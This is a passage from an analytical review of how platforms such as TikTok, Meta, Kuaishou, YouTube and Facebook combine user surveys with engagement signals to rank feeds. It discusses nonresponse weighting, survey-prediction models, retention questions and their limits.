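Four participants produced feeds much like the engagement ranking. Two did so deliberately because they thought a company would want to keep people on the site. The other two wanted educational and trustworthy feeds but did not know which news outlets were reliable, and they ended up favouring controversial posts. A platform that asked these two for their values would build a different feed from one that asked them to pick posts, even though both feeds would rest on stated preferences. Kim and colleagues conclude that a system should help such users find content that fits their values. This requires someone other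 than the user to decide what counts as trustworthy.

### Forecasting one's own rating

An outsider can check the accuracy of a person's forecast more easily than that of their regret or ideal, because the person later has the experience and can report on it. MovieLens is a non-commercial film recommendation site run by a research lab at the University of Minnesota. Members rate films they have seen, and the site predicts how they would rate others. From March 2023 to May 2024, MovieLens also asked members on its home page how they expected to rate particular films they said they had not seen.

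Chen and colleagues collected 26,020 of these forecasts. In 551 cases, the member rated the film at least a day later. The researchers excluded ratings that came sooner because many arrived within half an hour and looked like corrections from people who remembered they had already seen the film. They compared the members' forecasts with the site's own predictions and with those of several recommenders they trained on up to 33 million ratings. The strongest recommender combined all the machine predictions with facts about the film and the member.

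| Who or what made the forecast | Correlation with the later rating | Average error | Pairs of films in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| The member | 0.69 | 0.61 stars | 72% |
| The combined model | 0.59 | 0.72 stars | 66% |
| MovieLens | 0.34 | 0.84 stars | 56% |

To explain what members might know that a recommender does not, Chen and colleagues split a rating into four parts:

Rating = *q* + *μ* + *τ* + *ε*

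Here *q* is the film's general appeal, *μ* is how generously this member uses the scale, *τ* is the match between this member and this film, and *ε* is the effect of chance circumstances, such as mood or company, which nobody can forecast. A recommender can estimate *q* and *μ* well from many ratings, but it can estimate *τ* only as far as earlier ratings reveal the member's tastes. The member may also know that the trailer bored her, or that a friend with similar taste loved the film.

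If members have private knowledge of the match, their forecasts should predict the part of the rating that the two averages leave unexplained. Their forecasts correlated 0.63 with this part, while no machine's predictions correlated above 0.47. Adding the member's forecast to the combined model's inputs cut its mean squared error by 26%.

The comparison with MovieLens somewhat overstates the members' advantage. Most of the 551 films came from the hundred that the site ranked highest for each member, so the site's predictions for them were nearly all alike and could hardly correlate with anything. Among the 60 films from a broader selection, the site's correlation rose to 0.54, though members still did better, at 0.84. The trained recommenders are a fairer test and came closer to the members. When the task was to put one member's films in order, the difference between the member and the trained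 recommenders was too small to distinguish from chance. This matters for feeds, which depend more on putting items in the right order than on predicting their exact ratings.

Members also lost their advantage where the algorithms had plenty of data. In 238 cases, a member had rated a film at least a month before telling the site that she had not seen it. These were mostly old and popular films, and the members were heavy users. Their forecasts correlated 0.67 with their forgotten ratings, compared with 0.69 to 0.73 for the algorithms. These cases also help rule out one way the main result could be misleading. A member who predicts four stars might later give four stars just to be consistent, but here the ratings came before the predictions.

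Selection bias is harder to rule out. Members later rated 10.2% of the films they had predicted they would give five stars, but only 0.6% of those they had predicted they would give one, so few predictions of dislike could be checked. Members still did better when Chen and colleagues gave more weight to the kinds of prediction that were seldom followed by a rating. This correction assumes that, among predictions that look alike in the data, how much a member liked a film did not affect whether they rated it.

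For a social platform, the effort involved in asking is a bigger obstacle. Members ignored 98.8% of the prompts, which the methods in the next section try to get around. The researchers also couldn't save effort by reusing old answers, because a member's earlier forecasts about other films added no detectable accuracy, even when those films were similar. Asking for a forecast may be worthwhile for a two-hour film, but predicting whether you will like a ten-second clip takes about as long as watching it.

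The result counters part of Nielsen's complaint that people predict their own behaviour badly. He had some support from earlier research, including an experiment, cited by Chen and colleagues, in which people predicted their enjoyment of an event better from a stranger's reaction than from information about the event itself. MovieLens members do better, perhaps because they have rated so many films that they know both their tastes and the scale. But they were predicting the ratings they would later give, which may not reflect how much they enjoyed the film. A member who believes she ought to admire slow Swedish dramas could predict four stars, be bored by the film, and still give it four stars, and her prediction would count as perfect.

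### Four errors in what people report

The admirer of Swedish dramas is an example of *wanting to look good*, if only to herself. To try to limit this error, Kim and colleagues did not label any posts as "divisive" or "false", and they gave participants a fixed number of coins, so anyone who favoured science had to give up something else. They also had participants design a feed for an invented person, which allowed them to be frank without exposing their own habits. The researchers acknowledge that people may reason differently about someone else's feed than about their own. An anonymous survey about participants' own feeds would avoid that problem, but it would not remove the wish to think well of oneself.

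*Answering to please the researcher* is a different error, because the respondent cares about the study rather than her image. Someone who installs an extension called RegretsReporter knows what its makers hope to receive, and may report a video she would otherwise have ignored. Asking participants to rate every session reduces the pressure, since they can answer "no regret" and still complete the task. A general wish to be helpful would also barely distort comparisons between activities, because it would raise reported regret for all of them. The comparisons would suffer only if participants guessed that the researchers suspected recommended posts in particular. Researchers can make that guess harder by not revealing their hypothesis and by asking about many activities, as Guo and colleagues did.

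*Hindsight* affects answers when later events colour a judgement. A woman who watches videos for half an hour at lunchtime might call it a pleasant break at two o'clock, but regret it at eight because she missed a deadline at five. Guo and colleagues waited until the evening to ask, partly to avoid interrupting people and partly because they thought people needed time to compare what they had done with what they could have done. They limited one kind of hindsight by recording the reason for each session as it began, so that nobody could change it afterwards. Screenshots helped participants remember what they had seen. Even with both measures, later events such as the missed deadline could still affect the answers. Researchers could measure the effect of the delay by asking some participants immediately and others in the evening. Forecasts avoid the problem because people commit to them in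 advance.

Wording matters when a survey asks about "regret" because the word is so broad. Psychologists distinguish regret about how one made a decision from regret about how it turned out. A man who opens Instagram out of habit and finds photographs of a friend's wedding may regret opening it out of habit but be glad he saw the photographs. Guo and colleagues deliberately let participants mean either kind of regret, which makes the question easy to answer but the answers harder to act on. Separate questions would show whether a designer should respond to the habit, for example by removing notifications, or to a disappointing result by changing the ranking.

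The wording of the question may also have influenced how people divided their coins. Kim and colleagues asked about an ideal *news* feed, and the word "news" may have made people think of accuracy and balance. They might have answered differently if asked what they wanted to see after work. Giving each version to a random half of the participants would reveal any difference. Answers can also depend on what else is on the screen. Earlier experiments that Chen and colleagues cite found that when people are shown a predicted rating, their own rating moves closer to it. In a companion study with a similar survey, MovieLens members saw only the film's title and poster while they answered, so they couldn't see the site's prediction.

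### Regret and the imagined alternative

Even a sincere and carefully worded report of regret depends on a comparison that nobody observes. A user who regrets an hour of videos believes that some other use of the hour would have been better. Suppose the hour was worth 3 to her, on any scale, and she imagines that she could have spent it on a novel worth 5. If the app had been unavailable, however, she would have watched television, which was worth 2. Taking the videos away would prevent the regret but leave her worse off. Someone can also have no regrets about an hour because a better way to spend it never occurred to her.

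The regrets people report depend partly on when they are asked. Psychologists Gilovich and Medvec, whom Guo and colleagues cite, found that people regret their actions more in the short term and their inactions more in the long term. An evening survey can pick up regret about two hours of scrolling, but it will probably miss regret about never learning a language, which may take years to develop. A platform could therefore reduce same-day regret, perhaps by showing better videos, while users still neglected the things they would eventually most regret not doing.

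To find out what the alternative is worth, researchers need an experiment that changes what people do. The economists Allcott, Gentzkow and Song studied self-control experimentally in *Digital Addiction* (2022), which Kim and colleagues cite for the role of habit and limited self-control in social media use. A similar experiment could test a regret survey. Researchers could choose a random half of users and remove from their feeds the kinds of posts that people say they regret. They would then have to ask both groups about the whole evening, because a question about time on the app would miss whatever people did instead.

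## Turning a few survey answers into a ranking score

Platforms can ask about only a tiny share of what people watch. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, shows a satisfaction question on about 0.5% of video views, and users tap on fewer than 2% of those questions (Li, He and colleagues, 2026, *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*). That works out to less than one answer per 10,000 views, so someone who watches a hundred videos a day answers at most about once every hundred days.

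A feed needs a score for every video it might show, but platforms collect only a few survey answers. They use these to train a *survey-prediction model*, which estimates how any user would answer about any video. Engineers then add the estimate to the ranking score, alongside the predicted likes and replies.

### From one question to a score for every video

The answers come from *item-level surveys*, which are short questions about one video that the user has just seen. Meta picks viewing sessions on Facebook at random and shows a single question. Kuaishou asks only after someone has watched at least seven seconds or half of the video, so that they have some experience of it. But this means Kuaishou's model never learns from videos that people swipe away immediately, although it has to score those too. Random sampling is also limited, because users can answer only about videos that the existing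 system ranked high enough to show them.

*USM* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2024) describes two surveys that TikTok uses. In one, users say whether they like a video, dislike it or neither. In the other, they say whether it is suitable for TikTok. Anyone who answers "no" or "only for 18+" then picks a reason, such as that the video is hateful, sexually suggestive or uninteresting. A person can enjoy a video and still think it doesn't belong on TikTok, so a model trained on the second survey predicts something other than personal taste.

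People who answer a survey question differ from people who ignore it, which causes an error called *nonresponse bias*. The usual correction gives more weight to answers from people who seldom answer. Suppose a platform shows a question 1,000 times to keen users, who answer 10% of the time, and 1,000 times to reluctant users, who answer 1% of the time. Of the 100 keen answers, 80 say the user liked the video, as do 4 of the 10 reluctant answers. The raw figure is 84 out of 110, or 76%. But both groups were asked equally often, so the platform should weight each answer by one divided by the probability of answering, counting each keen answer 10 times and each reluctant answer 100 times. The weighted figure is (800 + 400) ÷ 2,000, or 60%.

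TikTok's engineers don't know those probabilities, so they train a second model to predict who will answer. One of its most useful inputs is how many surveys the person has submitted before. The engineers then use the weights when training the model that predicts survey answers. Yu and colleagues measure the benefit by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one (guessing gives 0.5). Weighting raised AUC from 0.742 to 0.766 for the satisfaction survey, and from 0.71 to 0.855 among the quarter of respondents with the lowest predicted chance of answering. But the correction was far from complete. On a survey about sexual content, the average prediction for that quarter was 74% too low before weighting and 46% too low after.

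All these checks use people who answered, since nobody can check a prediction about someone who never does. Weighting assumes that the reluctant users who respond resemble the reluctant users who don't. If reluctant users respond only when a video has annoyed them, weighting gives those annoyed answers more influence and makes the estimate worse. Large weights also make estimates unstable. In the example above, one reluctant user who changes her mind moves the result by five percentage points. Yu and colleagues add that some people may answer at random, which weighting doesn't fix.

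The survey-prediction model takes as its inputs mostly things the platform already has, such as the user's history, facts about the video and the existing predictions of likes and watch time. TikTok's version has a separate output for each possible answer, and the ranking score becomes

Score = Σ wᵢ × P(answerᵢ) + the other terms

where P(answerᵢ) is the estimated probability that this user would give answer *i*. The effect depends on the weights that engineers choose. Suppose a model predicts that the user would rate the taunt, the holiday photograph and the doctor's explanation from the earlier example highly, with probabilities of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.9. A weight of zero leaves their original scores unchanged.

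| Weight on the predicted rating | Taunt | Photograph | Doctor | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.224 | 0.157 | 0.088 | Taunt, photograph, doctor |
| 0.1 | 0.244 | 0.227 | 0.178 | Taunt, photograph, doctor |
| 0.2 | 0.264 | 0.297 | 0.268 | Photograph, doctor, taunt |
| 0.4 | 0.304 | 0.437 | 0.448 | Doctor, photograph, taunt |

If the weight were 0.1, the platform could truthfully say it ranks by survey answers, but the user would still see the same three posts in the same order.

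After TikTok launched its model, user reports fell by 1.75%, dislikes by 2.57% and the share of survey answers calling a video inappropriate by 2.06%, according to Yu and colleagues, most of whom work at the company. An earlier version of the model raised long-term retention by 0.01%.

### What predicted answers leave out

In January 2026, Meta published more detail about the survey-prediction model behind Facebook Reels, its short-video feed. The company asks users, "To what extent does this video match your interests?", on a scale from one to five. Engineers reduce the answers to two classes and weight them to account for nonresponse. They train a small model, called User True Interest Survey, that takes the main ranking system's predictions as input. Videos with a high predicted match get a modest boost, and videos with a low one move down.

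Meta's earlier rule of thumb for guessing people's interests had a precision of 48.3%, so fewer than half of the videos it marked as matching did match, according to users. The new model's precision was 63.2%. Recall, the share of matching videos that a method finds, rose from 45.4% to 66.1%, and accuracy rose from 59.5% to 71.5%.

Together, these figures imply that about 39% of the videos in Meta's evaluation were matches. Assuming that no video matched would have been right about 61% of the time, slightly more often than the old rule. The new model is clearly better, but it still makes many mistakes. Out of 1,000 such videos, it would find about 260 of the 394 that match, miss the other 134, and wrongly mark about 152 others as matches.

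In a test on more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4% and low ones fell by 6.84%. Total engagement rose by 5.2%, and violations of Meta's content rules fell by 0.34%. These figures come from Meta's announcement, which doesn't give margins of error or the length of the test. Better ratings are expected in a feed that ranks partly by predicted ratings. The rise in engagement is more informative because engineers trained the model to predict ratings, although it uses engagement predictions to do so.

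Outsiders can't tell how much the survey now affects the ranking. Meta's *Facebook Reels AI system*, a public explanation updated in June 2026, lists ten predictions that influence the ranking, all about things users do, such as how long someone will watch a reel and whether they will then move on to another. Meta presents the list as partial, so the survey model may well still be in use.

The deeper problem is that a survey-prediction model replaces what people say with inferences from their behaviour. Suppose a hundred people watch a video to the end and press "like", and seventy of them would say it was worth their time. If the data doesn't otherwise distinguish them, the model has to predict 0.7 for all hundred. The other thirty are the people the survey was supposed to help, but they will get more of these videos, just as they would have in a feed ranked by engagement. The model can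 recover the private knowledge in survey answers, of the kind that Chen and colleagues found among film-site members, only to the extent that people's behaviour reveals it.

A model trained on ratings can still learn average patterns, which is somewhat useful. If people who write angry replies also tend to give low ratings, the model will learn to count a predicted reply against a post. It learns the value of a reply from what respondents said, whereas X's engineers set that value by hand.

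The link the model learned between behaviour and satisfaction can go out of date once the feed relies on it. If people who finish a video tend to be satisfied, the model will favour videos that people finish, and creators will learn to hold the interesting part back until the end. Finishing a video will then be a weaker sign of satisfaction, and only new survey answers can reveal the change. Meta also uses its survey model's predictions to train the systems that gather candidate videos, so those systems can learn the survey model's mistakes.

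### Anchoring value in one trusted signal

If surveys are mainly good for working out how much each kind of behaviour should count, there may be easier ways to do that. In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) used a button on Twitter. They assumed that a user either values a recommendation or doesn't, which can't be observed directly, and tied this to one action whose meaning they trusted, which they call the *anchor*. Their anchor was pressing "See less often" on a notification that Twitter's algorithm had sent about a tweet. They assumed that nobody presses it on a notification they value.

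A made-up example shows how a rarely used button can help estimate how often a common action, such as a retweet, indicates value. Suppose half of all notifications are worthless to the people who get them, and users press the button on 1% of all notifications but never on ones they value. They must then press it on 2% of the worthless ones. Suppose also that they press it on only 0.2% of the notifications whose tweets they retweet. Then about a tenth of the retweeted ones were worthless (0.2 ÷ 2), so the probability that a retweet indicates value is 0.9.

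The same calculation goes wrong for clicks, because people often click on a notification to find out what it is before they decide to press "See less often". If they press it on 1.2% of the notifications they click, the calculation implies that 60% of the clicked ones were worthless, and clicking looks like a sign of dislike. When Milli and colleagues' model ignored the connection between clicking and the button, most actions appeared to make value less likely. They fixed this with a *Bayesian network*, a diagram of which events influence which others, by adding arrows from clicking and opening to the button. In the invented case, suppose people press the button on 4% of the worthless notifications they click. Then only 30% of clicked notifications were worthless (1.2 ÷ 4), and a click is mild evidence of value.

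With those arrows in place, the model gave these probabilities that a user valued a notification, starting from 0.5 before any behaviour was known:

| What the user did | Probability of value |
|---|---|
| Turned notifications off | 0 |
| Clicked on the notification | 0.65 |
| Watched the video | 0.77 |
| Clicked on a link in the tweet | 0.84 |
| Replied | 0.93 |

The model could also weight an action differently depending on another action, which a weighted sum of separate actions can't do. A long stay in the app was strong evidence of value (0.91) when the user had entered by opening the notification on her phone's home screen, but weaker evidence (0.64) when she had clicked on it while already in the app.

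The button alone doesn't supply all of this, because nobody observes which clicked notifications were worthless. The 4% in the invented case therefore has to be estimated another way. Milli and colleagues compared notifications that Twitter had sent at random with notifications that its algorithm had chosen, and assumed that none of the random ones had any value and half of the chosen ones did. The value of a click in their model depends heavily on this assumption. They call the method rough, and warn that an algorithm built to attract clicks will get more of them for reasons unrelated to value.

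The choice of anchor also limits what can count against a recommendation. People who love arguing, or who spend an evening watching clips and regret it, may never press "See less often", and the model will then count their behaviour as evidence of value. The figure of 0.93 for replies is hard to reconcile with the more recent finding that X's users tend to reply to posts they dispute, although people may reply to notifications and to posts in a feed for different reasons.

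Milli and colleagues fitted the model to three days of data from millions of users and judged it by whether the results looked reasonable, such as whether a retweet counted for more than a click. They chose not to report engagement figures, arguing that engagement can't be used to test a measure designed to differ from it. They propose checking the measure against surveys about what users value, which would be a much stronger test than plausibility, but they didn't do so.

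### Training the ranker on the answers themselves

Li and colleagues instead criticise the usual pipeline for being slow to reflect new survey answers. Engineers typically train the survey-prediction model separately and add it to the ranking system afterwards, while the main ranker learns from behaviour continuously. Simply adding the answers to the main ranker's training data would achieve very little, because there are so many behavioural records for each answer. Their system, EASQ, gives the answers their own part of the ranker, which behavioural data can't overwrite.

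The main network processes information about the user and the video by multiplying it by large tables of weights learned from behaviour. EASQ adds a correction to each table, and only survey answers can change that correction. It uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which builds the correction to a large table out of two thin ones. A table of 1,000 by 1,000 holds a million weights, while two thin tables with a width of eight hold 16,000 in total, a more realistic number to learn from scarce data.

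Two branches then work from the corrected numbers. The main branch learns to rank videos in the order that users' behaviour suggests. The satisfaction branch learns to rank videos that people called satisfying above those they called unsatisfying, and training it does not change the main network's weights. Another training rule uses pairs of videos with different answers to train the main branch to score the satisfying one higher, with the satisfaction branch as a reference. The researchers adapted this rule from direct preference optimization, a method for training language models on people's choices between two responses.

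In the live feed, only the main branch supplies scores. The survey shaped those scores during training, but the ranking formula has no survey term. Publishing the formula therefore wouldn't show outsiders how much weight the survey carries, whereas publishing a formula like TikTok's would.

Kuaishou tested EASQ for seven days in two settings, using about 5% of its traffic. Satisfied answers rose by 0.9% in one setting and 0.5% in the other, while dissatisfied answers fell by 0.7% and 1.1%. Watch time rose by about half a per cent in both, and a seven-day retention measure by about 0.04%. Li and colleagues, nearly all of whom work at Kuaishou, take the longer viewing as a sign of sustained value to users. A week is too short to show that, and Kleinberg and colleagues found that longer viewing is compatible with users being either better or worse off. The survey results are better evidence,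 but they cover single videos, so they would not show whether someone spent too long in an evening watching clips that were each satisfying.

### Asking whether people will come back

All of these methods depend on which question the survey asks. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) compared three questions at Meta, each in a separate survey. Between December 2024 and January 2025, they surveyed users of a large social media platform in 18 countries just after a recommended video. The survey could follow any video in the feed, including one the user had skipped, and users could decline to answer.

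| Survey | What users were asked | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Retentive relevance | How likely they were "to return to [platform] to view more posts like this" | 63,708 |
| Interest matching | "To what extent does this video match your interests?" | 58,872 |
| Worth your time | "Was this video worth your time?" | 76,263 |

The researchers interviewed eight people to find out whether the new question made sense, and seven could consistently tell it apart from the other two. To correct for nonresponse, they estimated each user's probability of answering, known as a *propensity score*. They chose these estimates so that, after weighting, respondents resembled everyone invited to answer in age, region, time on the platform and activity. The remaining differences were all below a tenth of a standard deviation. They also trimmed extreme scores so that a few unusual respondents would not dominate.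 As at TikTok, the correction can balance only the characteristics that the company records.

They then tried to predict whether each respondent would return the next day, defined as watching more than a minimal number of recommended videos. The inputs to their baseline model included 28 days of past activity, what the user had done that day, how she had reacted to the video, and her age group. Its predictions were right 78.0% of the time. Adding the answer about returning raised accuracy to 83.0%. Accuracy stayed at 78.0% with the "worth your time" answer and was 78.2% with the interest answer, neither of which was a statistically significant improvement. For users with little history, the return question raised accuracy from 73% to 76% and AUC from 0.63 to 0.70.

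A five-point gain from a single answer is large, but part of it may come from what people already know about their own plans and habits. A woman about to go on holiday knows that she won't open the app tomorrow, and someone who checks it on every bus ride knows that he will. Both can answer accurately without considering the video. This knowledge helps predict who returns, but it can't help rank one person's videos because it is the same for all of them. Ranking them requires information about how well each video suits the person. To show that the answers contain this information, the researchers would have to ask the same people about several videos and test whether the differences between each person's answers predict anything. They don't report such a test.

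The live system also has to rank videos without the actual survey answers. Bakhshi and colleagues trained a model to predict them from behavioural predictions, engagement rates, facts about the video and signs of dislike. Much of this overlaps with what the baseline model already had, so the five-point gain from real answers doesn't show how much predicted answers would add. The researchers also stress, in the survey's favour, that the answers share little information with any single engagement signal. That is a reason to collect answers, but the less they are related to behaviour, the harder they are to predict from it. At Kuaishou, by contrast, Li and colleagues defend their survey on the grounds that people behave as their answers would suggest. Neither finding can establish that a survey measures what users value.

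To train the model, Bakhshi and colleagues counted "likely" and "very likely" as positive and "unlikely" and "very unlikely" as negative. They dropped the neutral answers because including them made the model worse at separating the two sides. The model therefore estimates the share of positive answers among people who weren't neutral. Suppose that 40 people out of 100 say they are likely to return for more videos like this one, 10 say they are unlikely to, and 50 are neutral. The model learns a probability of 0.8, the same as for a video that 80 people would return for and 20 would not, although twice as many people want to see more of the second video.

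The model's prediction *p* then changes a video's ranking score according to two thresholds:

- If *p* is above 0.76, the score rises by a fixed amount α.
- If *p* is below 0.38, the score falls by β × (0.38 − *p*).
- In between, the score stays the same.

Meta doesn't publish α and β. With invented values of 0.05 for α and 0.5 for β, three videos might fare as follows.

| Video | Score before | Prediction *p* | Change | Score after |
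|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.80 | +0.05 | 0.65 |
| B | 0.62 | 0.20 | −0.5 × (0.38 − 0.20) = −0.09 | 0.53 |
| C | 0.63 | 0.60 | none | 0.63 |

Video A moves from last place to first, and video B drops from second to last. The boost is all or nothing, so a video at 0.77 gains as much as one at 0.99, while one at 0.75 gains nothing. The penalty starts near zero just under the lower threshold and grows as the prediction falls. Bakhshi and colleagues set the upper threshold so that users' answers would justify 80% of the boosts, and the lower one so that they would justify only 60% of the penalties. About 40% of the penalized videos are therefore ones the user would have come back for, but most of these lose little if their predictions lie just under the threshold.

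A 14-day experiment compared this ranking with the existing one.

| Measure | Change | Range at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions per user | +0.030 | +0.004 to +0.056 |
| Communication activity | +0.052 | +0.013 to +0.091 |
| Rate of likes | +0.169 | +0.069 to +0.269 |
| Rate of skips | −0.188 | −0.273 to −0.103 |
| Content that users reported | −1.36 | −1.47 to −1.25 |
| Negative feedback | −1.527 | −1.622 to −1.432 |
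| Presses of "not interested" | −2.6 | −3.9 to −1.3 |
| Reports relative to likes | −0.825 | −0.900 to −0.750 |

The paper labels these changes as percentages in one place and as percentage points in others. Percentages are more likely to be correct, because sessions per user are a count, which can't change by percentage points, and reports are probably too rare to fall by more than a whole point. If so, someone who opens the app ten times a day would open it one extra time in about eleven months, and a platform with a billion sessions a day would have 300,000 more each day.

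The experiment gives better evidence about complaints than about returning. The range for sessions only just excludes zero, whereas the falls in reports and negative feedback are larger and much more certain. The demotions alone might account for most of the fall in complaints, but the published results don't separate their effect from that of the boosts. The researchers also didn't report a comparison with a feed ranked by predicted "worth your time" or interest answers, so the experiment doesn't show that the return question was the best one to use. Meta's results for Reels give some reason to doubt that it was. The interest question hardly helped to predict who would come back, yet Meta reports that ranking by predicted answers to it improved engagement and retention.

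Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that next-day predictions and a two-week test can't establish longer-run value to users. They also note that their question covers one video at a time, not the session around it. Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) had made larger claims in a preprint of the paper, including that the question captures "longer term user intentions". The published version drops that phrase and adds the warning about the short time span, but keeps "Long-Term User Value" in the subtitle.

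### When the question is about returning

People who say they are likely to come back for more videos like this one are predicting their behaviour, not saying that they liked the video or want to see more. The party guest with the bowl of chips could truthfully say she will very likely eat more if the host refills it, and still hope he won't. A survey that collects such predictions is closer to measuring revealed preference in advance than to measuring stated preference.

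The way the company chose the question makes this worse. A company that tries several questions and keeps the one that best predicts return will tend to keep the one whose answers most resemble the behaviour it already tracks. It will discard a question about regret or wasted time if the answers don't predict return, even though such a question is meant to show where behaviour is misleading. The user in Kleinberg and colleagues' model kept opening the app after her feed became more moreish, although she got less from it. She would have answered "very likely" both before and after the change. "Was this worth your time?" might have revealed the difference, but it added nothing to the prediction of next-day return. In her case it shouldn't have, because she kept returning either way.

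Returning to a system is still a more considered choice than watching the next clip, as Agarwal and colleagues argued. The fall in complaints in Meta's experiment is also some evidence of what users want, since they press "not interested" to state a preference. But *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (2024) cites earlier research in which people returned to a system out of habit or compulsion, or because they had no alternative. According to the ethics checklist attached to the Meta paper, the paper discusses the risk of pursuing retention at the expense of well-being, but its discussion section doesn't mention that risk.

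"Unlikely" is a safer answer to act on than "likely", because few people feel compelled to return to something they expect to avoid. But it can mislead when a video has already met the viewer's need. Someone who learns to fix her tap from a two-minute video has no reason to come back for more videos about taps, and a feed that acted on her answer would demote a video she found useful. Such cases don't seem to be the norm, since average answers to the return question and the "worth your time" question correlated at 0.69 for videos about learning and home repairs, compared with 0.51 for videos about celebrities and fashion.

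Across all kinds of video the correlation was 0.63, which leaves about 60% of the variation in one set of answers unexplained by the other. Some of that is noise, but some probably comes from people who expect to return to videos they don't think are worth their time. Meta could find out how many such people there are by asking the same users both questions about the same video. It would then have to decide which answer to rank by when the two conflict.

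## What platforms did when surveys and engagement disagreed

For more than a decade, platforms have faced cases where users' survey answers favour one feed and their behaviour favours another. Companies have to decide which to follow, usually after an experiment has shown the downsides of each choice. They often announce the decision without disclosing the downsides, which outsiders know about mainly from leaked Facebook documents and a few remarks by YouTube's staff.

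### YouTube: from clicks to star ratings

YouTube's first correction, in 2012, was to count watch time instead of clicks, which replaced one measure of behaviour with another. In a 2021 account of its recommendation system, YouTube explains the switch with the example of a tennis fan looking for highlights of a Wimbledon match. He clicks on several promising titles but finds only people in their bedrooms talking about the match. A system that learns from clicks counts each click in the video's favour, even though the video disappointed him. Views fell by 20% immediately after the switch, but YouTube kept it. Cunningham and colleagues cite the 2021 account for the long-run rise in retention, but it contains no retention figure.

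Watch time can also be misleading, because people sometimes regret the time they spent watching. In late 2017, Arab News reported that Jim McFadden, a YouTube engineer, worried that too many people felt they had wasted their evenings on sports highlights and make-up tutorials. Since January of that year, YouTube had surveyed nearly 10% of its users and used their answers to predict which videos people would rank among the best they had watched recently. One version of the survey asked whether a video from the past week was "one of the best", "great", "about average", "poor" or "one of the worst". YouTube also gave less weight to the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, because people press them for different reasons.

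By 2021 the company was surveying users to rate videos from one to five stars and calculating *valued watchtime*, the time people spend watching videos they rate four or five stars. A model trained on the survey answers predicts the missing ratings, and engineers hold back some answers from training to test its predictions.

Valued watchtime is still a measure of time. Suppose people watch a rambling documentary for 30 minutes on average, and 40% of them would give it at least four stars, regardless of how long they watched. The documentary earns 12 valued minutes per viewer. A two-minute video about fixing a tap can earn at most 2, even if every viewer gives it five stars.

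The measure also depends on how generously people rate. Participants in a workshop reported by Cunningham and colleagues said it is hard to get answers other than four or five on a five-point scale. If 95% of ratings are that high, valued watchtime is almost the same as watch time. YouTube has tried a scale with more positive options: "not good", "good", "very good", "extremely good" and "absolutely outstanding".

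Neither the 2017 report nor the 2021 account gives the surveys' effect on watch time or return visits. In 2017 YouTube's main goal was still to maximise viewing time, according to Arab News. The Mozilla Foundation later argued that the company continued to put engagement ahead of people's well-being, despite what it said about satisfaction. YouTube's *Recommendations*, a public explanation of the system, still lists satisfaction surveys among the signals, but outsiders can't resolve the dispute without knowing how heavily the system weights them.

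Better evidence exists on how engagement changes when a platform shows people less of what they say they dislike. YouTube's surveys found that most viewers did not want recommendations of what it calls borderline content. In support, its account cites an experiment in which YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos and watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months. Cunningham and colleagues give a fuller version, taken from a 2017 book that quotes a YouTube engineer. Watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but it had recovered and overtaken the comparison group by three months. The workshop paper gives one to two weeks as the typical length of an experiment to decide whether to launch a feature, and in a test that short the demotion would probably have looked like a failure.

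YouTube also overrules viewers who say they are satisfied. Its executives acknowledged in 2017 that if a user called a video about a faked moon landing one of the best of the week, the system would recommend it and similar videos more widely. The company later had human evaluators judge videos' accuracy and potential harm, and trained a model on their judgements. Since 2019 it has demoted videos that this model classifies as borderline, regardless of how much viewers watch them or how highly they rate them. This cut by 70% the time Americans spent watching such videos through recommendations from channels they did not subscribe to.

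### Facebook counts comments in the name of well-being

In January 2018, Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook would favour posts that led to "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. He said research had found that passively consuming content, particularly video, was worse for people's well-being than interacting with others. He expected the time people spent on Facebook and some measures of engagement to fall.

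In *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, Hagey and Horwitz (2021) found a second reason in internal documents reviewed by the Wall Street Journal. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and people had been posting less about their own lives for years. Employees feared that users might eventually stop using Facebook. According to the American broadcaster KVIA, the company drew up its plan for the new metric in December 2017.

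Facebook's internal points system gave one point for a like, five for a reaction emoji or a reshare without text, and thirty for a significant comment, message or reshare. It then applied multipliers based on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. An angry face counted as a reaction, so it earned five times as much as a like. Nieman Lab (2021) explains that Facebook took reactions as a sign that a post had made a greater emotional impression.

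This formula did not measure well-being. The research Zuckerberg cited compared kinds of activity, and Facebook could not observe whether a particular exchange benefited anyone. It could count and predict comments, so it treated them as evidence of conversation, and conversation as evidence of well-being. But strangers insulting each other also produce comments, and the multipliers only partly corrected for this.

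The company was also trying to halt a decline in comments, so its business and well-being motives led to the same formula. An employee gave both motives in an internal training video, citing an "ethical duty" not to turn users into zombies with too much video and saying that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them.

BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, complained to Facebook that autumn about what the formula rewarded. His example was a BuzzFeed list of things white people are guilty of saying, which had received 16,000 comments. Many came from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing about race. If Facebook had counted every comment as significant, the comments would have been worth as much as 480,000 likes, before any multipliers.

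The change worked by the company's measures of use. In tests in August 2018, time spent fell as predicted, the decline in comments slowed, and the number of people using Facebook each day mostly improved. Users' reports are harder to interpret. Hagey and Horwitz write that Facebook's data scientists surveyed users repeatedly that summer, and many said their feeds had got worse. Yet Cunningham and colleagues cite leaked results from experiments that kept some users on the old ranking. In one, the new ranking raised the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5%. In another, a survey of 100,000 people measured general well-being, the stated purpose of the change, and found no difference after six months.

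Both sets of results could be right. Publishers and political parties wrote their posts for the new ranking, and users who remained on the old one saw those posts too. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had led it to increase its share of negative posts from half to 80%. If posts overall get angrier, both groups in the experiment are worse off, and the difference between them doesn't show it. Surveys repeated over time could detect such a decline, but they would also pick up everything else that changed people's opinion of Facebook in 2018.

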